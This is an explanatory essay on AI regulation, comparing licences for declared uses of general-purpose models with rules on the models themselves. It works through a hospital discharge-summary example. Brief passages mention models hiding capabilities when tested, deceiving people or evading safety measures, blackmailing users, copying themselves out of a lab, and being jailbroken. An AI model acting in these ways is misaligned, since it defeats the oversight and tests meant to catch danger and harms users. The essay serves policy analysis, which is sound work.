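# Licensing Deployments of General-Purpose AI Models Instead of Restricting the Models

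## What a deployment license is and why it was proposed

A deployment license is a government's permission to use an artificial intelligence model in one particular way that the applicant has described to a regulator in advance. It is unrelated to copyright or software licenses. The holder could run the model for the users, tasks and tools listed in the license, and would have to apply again for anything else. Deployment licensing is an alternative to model-level rules, which impose duties or limits on a model or its developer regardless of how the model is used. A cap on the computing power a company may use for training is one example of a model-level rule.

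The dispute concerns general-purpose models, which companies train on vast amounts of text and other data. Such a model can draft a contract, debug a program or explain a tax form, along with many things its developer never planned for. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, which the company owns. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Most people never handle the weights. They use a system, which combines the model with the software, instructions, filters and tools around it, such as a chat service or a coding assistant that can run commands on a computer.

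### The bounded-operation requirement

Deployment licensing is meant to address a problem with a stricter proposal, the bounded-operation requirement. Under that requirement, developers may build or run an AI system only if they can specify limits on its behavior and show that those limits hold.

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a short policy brief from ControlAI, sets out a version of licensing that a legislature could adopt. ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns against what it regards as an extinction risk from superintelligent AI. It wants governments to turn their AI safety institutes into regulators with the power to prohibit AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, AI that breaks out of its designated environment, AI that improves or develops other AI, and "unbounded" AI. The prohibitions would apply even to developers whose models are too small to need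 a license. If a developer violated them, the regulator could withdraw licenses, delete the system or pursue the developer under criminal law.

ControlAI calls an AI unbounded if nobody has a safety case for it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting; engineers in other hazardous industries write them too. ControlAI describes it as robust arguments for why the AI "won't use the capabilities of concern". Under this wording, a developer could concede that its model has a dangerous ability and still argue that safeguards (refusal training, filters, account checks, monitoring) will keep anyone from using it. In the British edition of the brief, ControlAI asks for a robust safety case "regarding capabilities of concern", which leaves open whether the developer must show that the model lacks the ability. Neither edition specifies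 how much evidence would be enough.

Three licenses accompany the prohibitions. A developer would need a training license for any model that takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of computer arithmetic) to train, and would have to submit a plan for reducing risks, including procedures for shutting down a system that poses unacceptable risks. Cloud providers and data centers would need a compute license above 10^17 FLOP per second, and would have to track their hardware and know their customers. A data center running nonstop at that rate would take 10^25 / 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach the training license's threshold. The compute license would therefore cover facilities much smaller than those where companies train their largest models.

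The application license covers developers who build applications on a model that already has its own license. Its purpose is to catch modifications that make the model more capable, so approval would be automatic for an application that brings no significant upgrade in capability. Unlike a deployment license, it takes no account of the users, the task or the data. A firm using an unmodified model in a hospital and a firm using the same model to collect debts would both get their licenses without further inquiry. In the American edition, ControlAI explains that without this license, an unscrupulous company could develop a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval for just one narrow use in one sector. ControlAI had therefore already considered something close to licensing deployments alone, and regarded it as a loophole.

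The group's later work moves further from licenses. In January 2026, a member of the House of Lords still described its British campaign as one for licensing advanced AI and requiring safety demonstrations before deployment, with the support of more than 100 parliamentarians, in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament as *Superintelligent AI* (2026). But ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted the same year, contains neither a license nor a clause on unbounded systems. The bill would criminalize developing, deploying or operating an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to neutralize or circumvent the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Ministers would prescribe precautions against material improvement in skills such as hacking and manipulation. Designated suppliers of computing power would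 keep a register of their customers and, so far as they knew it, each customer's purpose. Declaring a purpose would give a developer little protection, because someone charged with intentionally developing a superintelligent system could not plead that the work was an adjunct to research for other ends.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September 2026 as a private member's bill. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* (Out-Law News) notes that bills of this type very rarely become law. *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that speakers at an event in Parliament that month called for licensing requirements for advanced AI.

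### What it would take to be bounded

ControlAI's brief is a few pages long and leaves "bounded" mostly to the reader. Mateusz, in *Bounded AI might be viable*, a post of March 2025 on the forum LessWrong, works the notion out in more detail. A Bounded AI, on this account, is a system that

- can have large effects,
- has those effects only within a chosen domain of application, and
- obeys constraints inside that domain, so that it does no great damage there either.

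An Unbounded AI is a system for which nobody can justify an upper limit on capabilities low enough to rule out catastrophe. The hope behind the distinction is that there is an intermediate range of systems, strong enough in some areas to deliver much of what people want from superintelligence but weak enough in others that operators could always stop them. Mateusz calls this a conjecture and lists the existence of such a range as an open question.

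To decide whether a system is bounded, one writes what Mateusz calls a "spec", which describes how large the system's effects could be and how readily people could interrupt them, both inside and outside the domain. The system is bounded if one can infer from the spec that deploying it will not cause unacceptable damage. The larger or less well understood the possible effects are, the stronger the assurance must be that people can interrupt them. A domain that people understand poorly and that carries large risks fails outright, because nobody could complete the spec. Mateusz puts the automation of AI safety research in this class, except for subtasks that people can reliably check.

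One of the worked examples is a laboratory assistant that searches for drug candidates and tests them in glassware or on organoids (small lab-grown tissues that imitate organs). It must read the literature, use research tools and design experiments. A trustworthy outside party, either a person or a non-AI program, assesses each experiment before it runs. The assistant must also lack certain capabilities. It should not be good at modeling human psychology, which would help it persuade people, and it should not know enough computer engineering to copy itself out of the laboratory.

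That list is hard to draw up for a general-purpose model. The training that enables a model to read a chemistry paper also gives it a working knowledge of argument, software and people. Its developer can test for a dangerous ability and find it, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. Mateusz points out that a model's capabilities may expand once someone places it in an "agent scaffolding", software that lets the model plan and act through tools, so a test of the bare model can miss what a later system will do. The Centre for Future Generations adds, in *Why we should regulate AI before deployment*, that a sufficiently advanced model might recognize a test and hide what it can do. Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that the difficulty comes from how developers make these systems, because a neural network learns to reach goals without explicit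 instructions, so nobody can reliably determine which actions it will take.

The second problem has more to do with logic than with testing. Two of the spec's four questions are about effects *outside the domain*, but a general-purpose model has no domain until somebody gives it one, so those questions can't be answered for the weights alone. A regulator that required a complete spec for every model would have to refuse all general-purpose models, and the bounded-operation requirement would in effect ban them.

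Mateusz gives some reasons to think that useful limits are achievable. Language models of early 2025 had uneven abilities. OpenAI's o1, for example, could answer doctoral-level questions but could not play tic-tac-toe optimally, even after instruction. AlphaFold, which helps biologists and does little else, shows that a powerful AI can be narrow. But AlphaFold is not a general-purpose model, and o1's weaknesses are weak evidence for a safety case because they were accidents of training that no developer had specified or promised to preserve. Mateusz concedes that it is unclear how long such gaps will last.

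Some proposals in this family would still allow general-purpose models. Aguirre sees the danger in the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would require extensive guarantees of safety and controllability, before both development and deployment, only for the most capable and dangerous systems. A system with two of the three traits falls into a middle band that, according to the essay's website, Keep The Future Human, "will require major efforts to manage". A highly capable general model that acts only under close human direction might belong there. The efforts required would depend heavily on where the model is used and who supervises it, which are facts about a deployment.

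### Licensing the use instead of the model

The proposed solution is for the regulator to license a single declared deployment of the model. Someone must set bounds on that deployment, but the developer no longer has to set bounds on the model itself.

Licensing deployments only makes sense if one distinguishes between the model, the system and the deployment. The model is the weights. The system is the model plus its instructions, filters and tools. Mateusz argues that the capabilities of this whole system determine the effects people care about, since tools may expand what the model can do and monitors may limit it. The deployment is the system as used by particular people for a particular purpose. The same note-taking system used in a hospital and in a police station counts as two deployments, because the users, the data and the possible failures differ.

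Suppose a hospital wants to use a general-purpose model to draft discharge summaries, the documents it sends to a patient's own doctor when a stay ends, with the diagnosis, the treatment and the medicines to continue. Doctors write these at the end of long shifts, and many would be glad of a draft. A license for this deployment might look as follows.

| Term of the license | Hospital discharge summaries |
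|---|---|
| Model and system | One named version of the model, with fixed instructions and filters |
| Users | Ward doctors at the hospital, through their staff accounts |
| Task | Drafting a summary for a patient who is about to leave; a doctor corrects and signs it |
| Tools | Read-only search of the patient record and the hospital's list of medicines; no web access, email or running of code |
| Data access | Records of patients on the doctor's own ward; the developer may not train on them |
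| Monitoring | A log of every request and draft, automatic flags on requests that have nothing to do with a summary, and a monthly review of a random sample by a pharmacist |
| Grounds for suspension | Use for other tasks, serious errors above an agreed rate, an unreported change of model or tools, gaps in the log |

These terms make it possible to answer the four questions. Inside the domain, the worst likely effect is that a tired doctor signs for a wrong medicine or dose without noticing. That is serious, but it affects one patient at a time, and the doctor can refuse to sign or the hospital can switch the system off. Outside the domain, the system has almost no way to act, because it can only put text on a doctor's screen and cannot send messages or run programs. Answering the questions did not require anyone to establish what the model could do with other tools and other users. If the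 hospital later wanted the system to enter prescriptions as well, it would need a new license, because the tools and the task would change and the old answers would no longer apply.

Licensing a deployment saves considerable effort. A developer that must bound its model has to show that no use of it, by anyone, leads to unacceptable harm, while an applicant for the hospital license has to show this for only one use. The applicant must also show that the real use will stay within the declared one, which the developer of a bounded model would not have to do. Nearly every line after the task in the table serves that second purpose.

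Mateusz adds that measures applied after training contain a model only if it is too weak, in the relevant respects, to get around them. A filter that contains one model may therefore not contain its successor, which is a problem for anyone who would leave the model entirely alone. This concern may be remote for the hospital, because its system has so few tools. It is much more pressing for a software agent with access to a company's servers, and the regulator could hardly judge that deployment without learning a good deal about the model.

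No single published proposal appears to set out the whole scheme, but several contain parts of it. Mateusz suggests that governments could require a specification for each high-risk application, covering the limits on its capabilities, its safety measures, its domain and the means of keeping it within that domain. This specification would contain most of what a deployment license needs, but the suggestion does not include an authority to issue licenses. ControlAI adds that authority, along with a safety case and the power to revoke licenses. A model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, would issue permits for AI systems but take their intended use into account. As *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* summarizes it, a new agency would sort systems into four levels of concern, check those of medium concern monthly for gains in capability and require permits for those of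 high concern, with a fast track where the use case warrants one. Aguirre's proposal for lighter oversight of specialized systems would also make the requirements depend partly on what a system is for.

The scheme draws on these authors' work, but most of them would reject its conclusion that the model itself should be left unrestricted. ControlAI wants a license before training begins, and Aguirre wants hard caps on computing power. The idea of leaving the model unrestricted comes instead from use-based regulation, the view that law should govern what people do with a model. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued against licensing models because it would probably be ineffective or counterproductive and concentrate power. Two-stage licensing is a possible compromise, in which the model needs its own license before anyone applies to deploy it.

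There are three objections to using deployment licenses without that extra stage, and each describes a way the model could be used outside any declared use. One is misuse. A doctor, or someone with a doctor's password, might use a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent) to get help with something unrelated to patients.

Weights can also be stolen. A thief can run the copied model without the hospital's filters, accounts or logs, and has no license that could be revoked. The Centre for Future Generations counts theft and accidental spread among its reasons for regulating before deployment. Lawful publication has the same effect as theft, because anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and run it under whatever terms they like.

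The last objection concerns a company's internal use of its own model, which may begin months before any customer sees the product. The Centre for Future Generations observes that developers might even create dangerous versions of a model on purpose to improve their safety methods, much as some virologists make a virus more dangerous to study it. If only deployments to customers need a license, a company could do this work without one.

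## The case for licensing uses and leaving models alone

Most people who have argued for leaving models unrestricted did not have a licensing scheme in mind. Several were writing about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of very large models to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or enable critical harm. The governor vetoed the bill, but people still use the arguments. Some of them support deployment licenses well, while others count against licenses of any kind or prove less about models than their proponents think.

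### Context that the model lacks

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most general argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They hold that most safety questions have no answer until somebody specifies who is using a model and in what setting. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. In small tests, they found that language models could use public information about a person to write a persuasive phishing email tailored to them. But the email may mention only an urgent deadline and a link to click. The harmful content is on the linked web page, which the criminal has no reason to show the model, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

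Narayanan and Kapoor think developers might eventually fix jailbreaks, but no amount of training can supply a fact that the user withholds. They make the same point about disinformation, citing research in which true but misleading posts did about 50 times as much as false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy. A propagandist could get accurate news summaries from a model that never writes falsehoods, then add the misleading framing. They also apply the point to biological weapons. Most of an attacker's questions would be about ordinary synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it never helped an attacker.

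Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defenses outside the model. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses already catch phishing, whether a person or a model wrote it. Companies that host models can review an account's past activity, which is easier than judging each request as it arrives because an analyst may have hundreds of queries to examine. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

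They allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to make them. Memorized copyrighted text is another exception. They also listed nonconsensual intimate images until a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the subject consented. They then removed that case from the exceptions, but added that refusing to generate any nudes is a worthwhile trade-off, which many developers make.

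Cullen O'Keefe replied within weeks in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He says the essay makes several important points but rejects its general claim. He argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or the deployment. In his view, choosing among them takes skill, and blanket statements that exclude either level are unhelpful.

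O'Keefe has the stronger argument here, because the remark about nudes shifts the question from whether a model can tell good requests from bad ones to how much people lose when it refuses both. If it refused all requests for emails, nearly everyone would lose. If it refused to explain how to make a particular virus spread more easily, a small number of virologists would lose, and a developer could make other arrangements for them. Some model-level measures don't even rely on refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering the data a model learns from, so that the protection is in the weights. There may be few harms for which refusing everyone causes so little loss, but they include some of the worst.

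The argument about context still holds when misuse consists of ordinary-looking requests, because no training will enable a model to tell a criminal from a marketer. But the argument weakens as the model handles more of the crime. Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning of AI that can carry out a whole attack by searching social media profiles, writing the email, taking over the account, copying out the data and hiding the traces. An agent that did all of this would have the malicious steps in its own instructions, and could be trained to refuse them. A careful criminal might respond by splitting the work among several accounts.

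The missing context can also come from outside the conversation. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that safety systems usually infer a user's situation from the request, so users can easily misrepresent it. The paper proposes verifying users through their institutional affiliation or bank-style identity checks, and letting the model answer a sensitive question only for people with the right credentials. A deployment license could require this. In the hospital example, the staff accounts establish that the user is a ward doctor, and the patient record establishes that there is a patient to discharge. The phishing argument therefore supports licensing uses more than it supports leaving models alone, since it explains what a license adds that the developer could not build in.

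### What a rule for every use must leave out

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) compares general-purpose models with older systems built for a single task, such as scoring loan applicants or screening tenants. The older systems all help someone make a decision about a person, so they raise similar concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability, and one law can reasonably cover them. The concerns raised by a general-purpose model vary with its use. Writing children's stories raises questions about what is suitable for a child, while writing legal documents raises questions about invented citations and client confidentiality.

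A rule that covers both uses cannot depend on the details that make either one risky. It can refer only to what the uses share, usually a technical property such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. Wang and colleagues call such rules broad in scope but shallow in substance. A threshold for computing power can miss a bot that spreads misinformation but took little computing power to train, and include a large climate model that harms nobody.

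Companies can also design around a technical definition. European law on genetically modified crops targeted those made with recombinant DNA, a method of combining genetic material. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can yield crops with the same commercial traits. These crops fall outside the definition but may be at least as risky as those the law covers.

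Evaluators of an older, single-task system know what it should do and which inputs it will receive, and other evaluators can repeat their measurements. Wang and colleagues argue that evaluators of a general-purpose model have none of these advantages, and that scores on general benchmarks often provide little information about how well the model will do a particular job.

Nobody can say how accurate a general-purpose model is across all its uses, but a deployment license would give evaluators a specific use to test. If a hospital wanted to use a model to draft discharge summaries, a regulator could have pharmacists compare several hundred drafts with the patients' records and count the wrong doses. The result would hold only for the configuration they tested, because new instructions or further training can change a model's behavior markedly. That is a good reason for the hospital's license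 to name one version of the model and fix its instructions.

Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators generally aim at applications and consequences. They keep rules on the technology as a last resort, subject to three conditions:

- rules that ignore the technology are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question;
- the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology or the way it is configured;
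- the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

Their leading candidate is catastrophic harm, such as the use of AI to create biological weapons or the loss of control over an advanced system, because a penalty afterward would come too late. They also consider requiring image generators to have filters against intimate images of real people. They reject any general exemption for model developers, which keep control over the systems they release and hold immense market power.

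Wang and colleagues' discussion of biological weapons suggests that the most useful license may have nothing to do with AI, a possibility the debate tends to overlook. An attacker needs materials, equipment and skilled laboratory work as well as information, and governments can screen orders for hazardous materials and license the researchers who handle dangerous organisms. Wang and colleagues would have regulators identify which of these physical barriers a capable model helps people get around, and strengthen protection there.

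### Makers of general tools

Jeremy Howard, who co-wrote the paper behind the training method that language models still broadly follow, attacked SB 1047 on technical grounds. In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), he distinguishes *release* from *deployment*, terms the bill left undefined. Release means giving the weights and code to someone else, free or for money. Deployment means running a system that uses them, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Howard would regulate deployment but not release.

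Howard prints the first ten weights of Meta's Llama 3, all tiny decimals, and observes that numbers do nothing by themselves. The program that runs the model multiplies and adds lists of numbers and returns another list. He argues that harm becomes possible only when somebody connects that output to people or other systems, which he counts as deployment. His definition includes use inside the developer's own company, and he sees no safety reason to treat that differently from use by customers. It also includes connecting a half-trained model to outside systems to test it. A licensing law that adopted his definition would cover internal use.

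He also argues that a developer cannot give a lasting guarantee about a model it has released. Other developers took Qwen 2, a Chinese model that called reports of detention camps in Xinjiang a complete lie, and trained it further for about 0.03% of the original training time. The new version, Dolphin, stated that China had detained an estimated one million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims. Under one proposal for SB 1047, the original developer would have remained responsible for modified versions until someone else had spent 25% of the original computation on them. Qwen's makers would therefore have been responsible for Dolphin, even though it did the opposite of what they intended on these topics.

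Howard concludes from this that a model is neither safe nor unsafe, much as nobody can guarantee that pen and paper will never be used to write a blackmail note. In an earlier passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes on his blog, Howard compared developers to the makers of web browsers and calculators. He argued that if developers were liable for every misuse, only large companies with well-funded legal teams would make such tools. He wanted high-risk uses, such as healthcare, to be regulated instead.

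Andrew Ng, founder of the online school DeepLearning.AI, reaches the same conclusion from examples of actual laws. In *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology*, he praises a ban on fake product reviews by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. A model cannot distinguish a real customer who wants help with a review from a spammer who has never used the product, so the ban applies to the fake review and not to the model's maker. He also praises the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that had passed only the Senate when he wrote. It would impose civil penalties for making and distributing sexual deepfakes without consent, and would apply equally to someone who drew the image by hand in Microsoft Paint. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a financial stake in AI companies, notes that the law punishes assault with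 a hammer without a special regime for how hammers are made.

These arguments work well against holding developers responsible for everything that strangers do, but less well against having any rules on release. Explosives in a locked store, like unused model weights, do nothing by themselves, but the law still controls who may buy them because waiting for an explosion would be a poor policy. Howard's point about further training can also support rules on release, because if nobody can keep safeguards on a released model, the decision to release it is the developer's last chance to prevent some kinds of misuse. Howard accepts that requiring proof of safety before release would block open release of the largest models. He rejects the requirement for that reason, because outside researchers need the weights to study models and improve their safety, and because power would otherwise concentrate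 in a few large companies. Those benefits are serious, but someone has to weigh them against the harm that a given model could do, and the fact that weights are numbers doesn't determine which is greater.

His own amendment to SB 1047 also relies on a technical property of the models. It would place legal duties on deployments, but only on those of a "covered system", one whose component models together took more than a set amount of computing power to train.

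### Capability and conduct

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a moral version of the argument when the Trump administration was considering tests of new models before release. In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026) argues that every person is capable of crime, yet governments punish crimes rather than imprison everyone as a precaution. He wants regulators to judge AI systems the same way, by what they do in practice. He would keep tests before deployment as a baseline, with continuous independent assessment afterward. Stoica co-founded Arena, a company that compares AI models, so he has a commercial interest in evaluation.

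He would make obligations grow with a system's impact, its autonomy and the number of people exposed to it. He does not turn these factors into tiers, but they suggest how a regulator might decide which uses need a license. The hospital's drafting system has considerable impact, since a medication error can be serious, but it has little autonomy and affects only one hospital's patients. That might justify a license with moderate terms. If the hospital let the system enter prescriptions by itself, or if a national health service adopted it everywhere, its greater autonomy or reach would justify stricter terms. Using the same model to write a birthday poem would require no license.

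The analogy with people has limits. The threat of prison deters people but cannot deter a model, so a court would have to hold the developer, the operator or the user responsible. Unlike a person, a model can also run as thousands of copies at once. And governments restrict dangerous capabilities before anyone commits a crime, for example by requiring permits for explosives. Stoica's own examples, driving and practicing medicine, both involve proof of competence in advance.

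His most practical argument is a bigger problem for deployment licensing than for model-level rules. He says testers cannot anticipate every task, tool and setting that an AI system will encounter, including tools that do not exist yet. A regulator that approves declared uses faces the same difficulty whenever the declared use is broad. The hospital license is workable because it lists only one task and two tools. A public chat service would have to declare that anyone may ask it anything, which gives the regulator almost nothing to assess. Stoica's remedy is continued observation, and a license with monitoring and grounds for suspension would provide some of that. But for open-ended products, the regulator would have to rely mostly on monitoring rather than prior approval.

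### Copies and speech

Another objection to controlling the weights themselves is that they are easy to copy. Howard notes that no technical measure can confine released weights to a chosen group. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

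Narayanan and Kapoor extend this objection to models that a malicious group trains itself. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they argue that such a group could ignore a licensing law, and that falling costs would make the group increasingly hard to find. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 44. They estimated that Falcon, then among the most capable open language models, cost less than a million dollars to train. In their view, licensing would delay such groups by a few years at most, while leaving a handful of companies in control of the best models.

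Some groups will ignore a training license. This is a substantial objection to licensing models, but it applies to deployment licenses as well, because a group that ignores the first will not apply for the second before running a phishing operation. Deployment licenses mainly govern people who intend to obey the law, or who at least run a business that a regulator can find.

The other objection comes from American constitutional law. Under the First Amendment, courts presume that a prior restraint (a rule or order that stops speech before it happens) is unconstitutional. If publishing weights counts as speech, requiring a license to publish them looks like a prior restraint. Supporters of this view often cite a 1990s case about Snuffle, an encryption program by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein. According to Lawfare, a federal appeals court held that the program's source code was expressive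 enough to be protected even though it also performed a function, partly because programmers write source code for other people to read. The court later agreed to rehear the case and withdrew that opinion, so it is a weak precedent.

Weights are a harder case than source code because nobody writes them by hand and hardly anyone can read meaning in them. Still, a Lawfare article argues that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to be treated as "pure speech". A restriction would then face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts apply. The article calls this contestable and does not conclude that AI is beyond regulation. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) defends protection on other grounds as well, including rights to information and editorial control.

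The opposing view is at least as well supported. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that limiting the transfer of dangerous weights regulates what the weights do, since they generally express nothing. Courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions on source code, which is far more expressive. Salib, in the *Washington University Law Review*, argues that a chatbot's answer is neither the user's speech nor the developer's, because neither thought of it or endorsed it. He would still give AI some protection as a tool for speech, as courts do for loudspeakers. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime. In other areas, such protections have included clear criteria, prompt decisions and access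 to a court.

If Vagle is right, speech law affects how a government may license models more than whether it may do so. It would also affect deployment licenses, sometimes more directly. If a newspaper had to describe its plans to a regulator and wait for approval before using a model to help draft articles, that requirement would resemble the old licensing of the press more closely than a rule about model weights does. Howard recalls that in 1501 Pope Alexander VI required printers to get the church's permission before publishing books, which restricted the use of presses rather than their construction. The hospital's discharge summaries raise much less of a problem because they are clinical records in a field that governments already regulate closely.

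### Three separate claims

"Regulate uses, not models" combines three claims that need separate support: that the law should govern what people do with AI, that some uses should need permission in advance, and that the law should place no restrictions on models. Writers in this debate disagree about these claims.

| Source | Rules on use | Permission in advance | Rules on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
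| Narayanan and Kapoor | Defenses where attacks land; monitoring by hosts | Not proposed | Oppose licensing; favor built-in refusals for a few kinds of content |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, as the normal approach | Not proposed for AI in general | Last resort, under three conditions |
| Howard | Yes, including internal use | Not proposed; favors testing and oversight of systems | Opposes rules on release |
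| Ng | Penalties for harmful applications | Not proposed | Opposes them |
| Stoica | Continuous assessment and liability | Testing and certification as a baseline | Opposes making capability the main target |

None of them defends a general system of deployment licenses. Ng's two examples are penalties for people who have already done something wrong, and these don't require anyone to apply for permission. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, rejects licenses as the main tool for regulating AI. He prefers behavioral standards that apply to every AI provider, licensed or not. Drawing on his experience with more than three million licenses to use the airwaves, he writes that a license excludes everyone who lacks one, and that broadcasters gradually weakened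 the public duties attached to theirs while keeping the commercial advantage.

His old agency, the FCC, also shows that a regulator can license uses and still set rules for the thing used. It licenses particular uses of the airwaves and separately sets technical standards for devices that emit radio signals. Even the manufacturer of Tickle Me Elmo, a battery-powered toy, had to meet those standards, though the toy's owner needed no license and could play with it anywhere.

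The European Union's AI Act shows that a legislature can adopt both approaches, though the combination may be clumsy. According to Stoica, the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to assess them against a purpose defined in advance. It also places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* calls the Act's line between model and system somewhat artificial, and notes that the Act defines a "serious incident" only for systems.

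Leaving models alone does not guarantee lighter regulation. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble* finds that most activity on AI in American state legislatures already concerns something other than how developers build systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that rules on use can be as onerous as rules on models, and often much more so, citing the EU AI Act and several state bills. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* points to another writer's argument that regulating only by use or risk often makes regulation far broader in scope. A model-level rule might bind a few large developers, while a deployment license could require paperwork from every hospital that wants to use AI for discharge summaries.

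Someone who supports licensing uses needs a further premise to conclude that models should be left unrestricted. The premise could be that licenses, together with ordinary law and defenses such as email scanners, would prevent enough of the serious harm, or that rules on the model would do more harm than they prevented. Howard and Ng come closest to arguing for the second, because of what open models contribute to research and competition. Whether the first is true depends on how often people can use a capable model outside any license, and how much damage they can do before anyone stops them.

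## The case for rules on the model, alone or alongside deployment licenses

The argument for model-level rules is that a license for declared uses does not cover every way a model can cause harm. Training gives some models dangerous abilities before anyone has chosen a use for them. Someone who steals such a model will not apply for a license, and a developer may not need one to run its own model. If the possible harm is severe enough, some legal duties therefore have to cover the model or its developer before anyone applies for a license.

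Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, use hiring software to show that a danger can arise as early as training. A system that evaluates job candidates is risky because of what it is used for, but the model underneath may already pose a different risk during training if it is acquiring the ability to deceive people or get around safety measures. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that users can rarely detect such a trait or do anything about it. If an AI system blackmailed or defrauded its own users, a rule on use would put the burden on the victims.

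A model's weights do not fully determine its abilities, however, since tools and further training can extend them. This weakens any rule based on a single test of the model, but it does little to support deployment licenses, because someone who adds tools to a stolen copy will not report the change.

The argument about routes depends partly on how a legislature drafts the license. Howard's broad definition of deployment, for example, would require a license for internal use, though no definition would bring theft under a license. A legislature can regulate the developer before the weights are stolen, but afterward the authorities can only look for the thief.

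The three steps directly support model-level rules such as a duty to guard the weights, which doesn't limit the model's capabilities. The case for banning the training of certain models, or for requiring a license before training begins, also requires the claim that guarding and testing the model would not be enough.

### Licensing deployment and licensing development

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the case in more detail than most. Its 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. Cullen O'Keefe, one of the six main authors, later answered Narayanan and Kapoor. The paper is about "frontier" models, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Many of the duties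 it proposed would therefore apply before anyone knew whether a particular model was dangerous.

They describe three problems that reinforce one another:

- **Unexpected capabilities.** Some abilities, such as answering questions in Farsi, have appeared quite suddenly as developers made models larger, although researchers dispute how sudden these jumps really are. Nobody can test every task. Users have also found abilities after release, for instance by simply asking a model to reason step by step.
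- **Deployment safety.** Determined users find ways around safeguards, and a developer cannot design a safeguard against an ability it has not discovered.
- **Proliferation.** Training a leading model is expensive but running one is cheap, so many more people could misuse a model than could build it. Copies spread through publication, theft and imitation.

Together, these problems mean that criminals could have access to a dangerous ability before the developer knows it exists. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulating easily identified users in a few safety-critical sectors might leave some of the worst risks unaddressed. That is a fair criticism of licensing uses alone, because some of the easiest users to regulate, such as hospitals, are among the least likely to build a weapon.

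Anderljung and colleagues also discussed a "deployment license", but theirs was much broader than permission for one hospital's discharge summaries. It would allow a developer to release a new model widely after showing that it met a set of safety standards, much as a drug company must test a drug before selling it. In that respect, the license is already a rule on the model.

They argued that even this broader license might be inadequate for models capable of large-scale harm. Someone could steal or leak the weights before release. Developers also let employees and paid testers use models on a smaller scale before release, which blurs the line between development and deployment. And a company might never release a model, but use it to create intellectual property that it sells in some other form. A license for a single declared use has all these gaps too.

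They therefore suggested a development license as a complement. To get one, a developer might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of risks and safety incidents, and assess the risks before starting a new training run. The regulator would also learn about models earlier, which would help it keep its rules up to date.

American law has some precedents for regulating research and possession. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate and fly under restrictions, even when the flights are only for research. The Federal Select Agent Program is a closer parallel because it regulates possession itself: most people who have certain dangerous germs or toxins must register, undergo security checks and accept inspections. But the government can list these by name, whereas it would have to guess which unfinished models will be dangerous, probably from the computing power their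 developers use.

Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches seemed inadequate, and that it could be excessive for the systems of 2023. They warned that hasty rules could hinder safety research and strengthen established companies, and that a regulator without enough expertise might come to depend on the industry it supervised. The case for acting has since grown stronger, at least on hacking risks. Anthropic reported in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, that its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. The worry about regulators' expertise applies as much as it did in 2023.

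### Testimony to Canada's parliament

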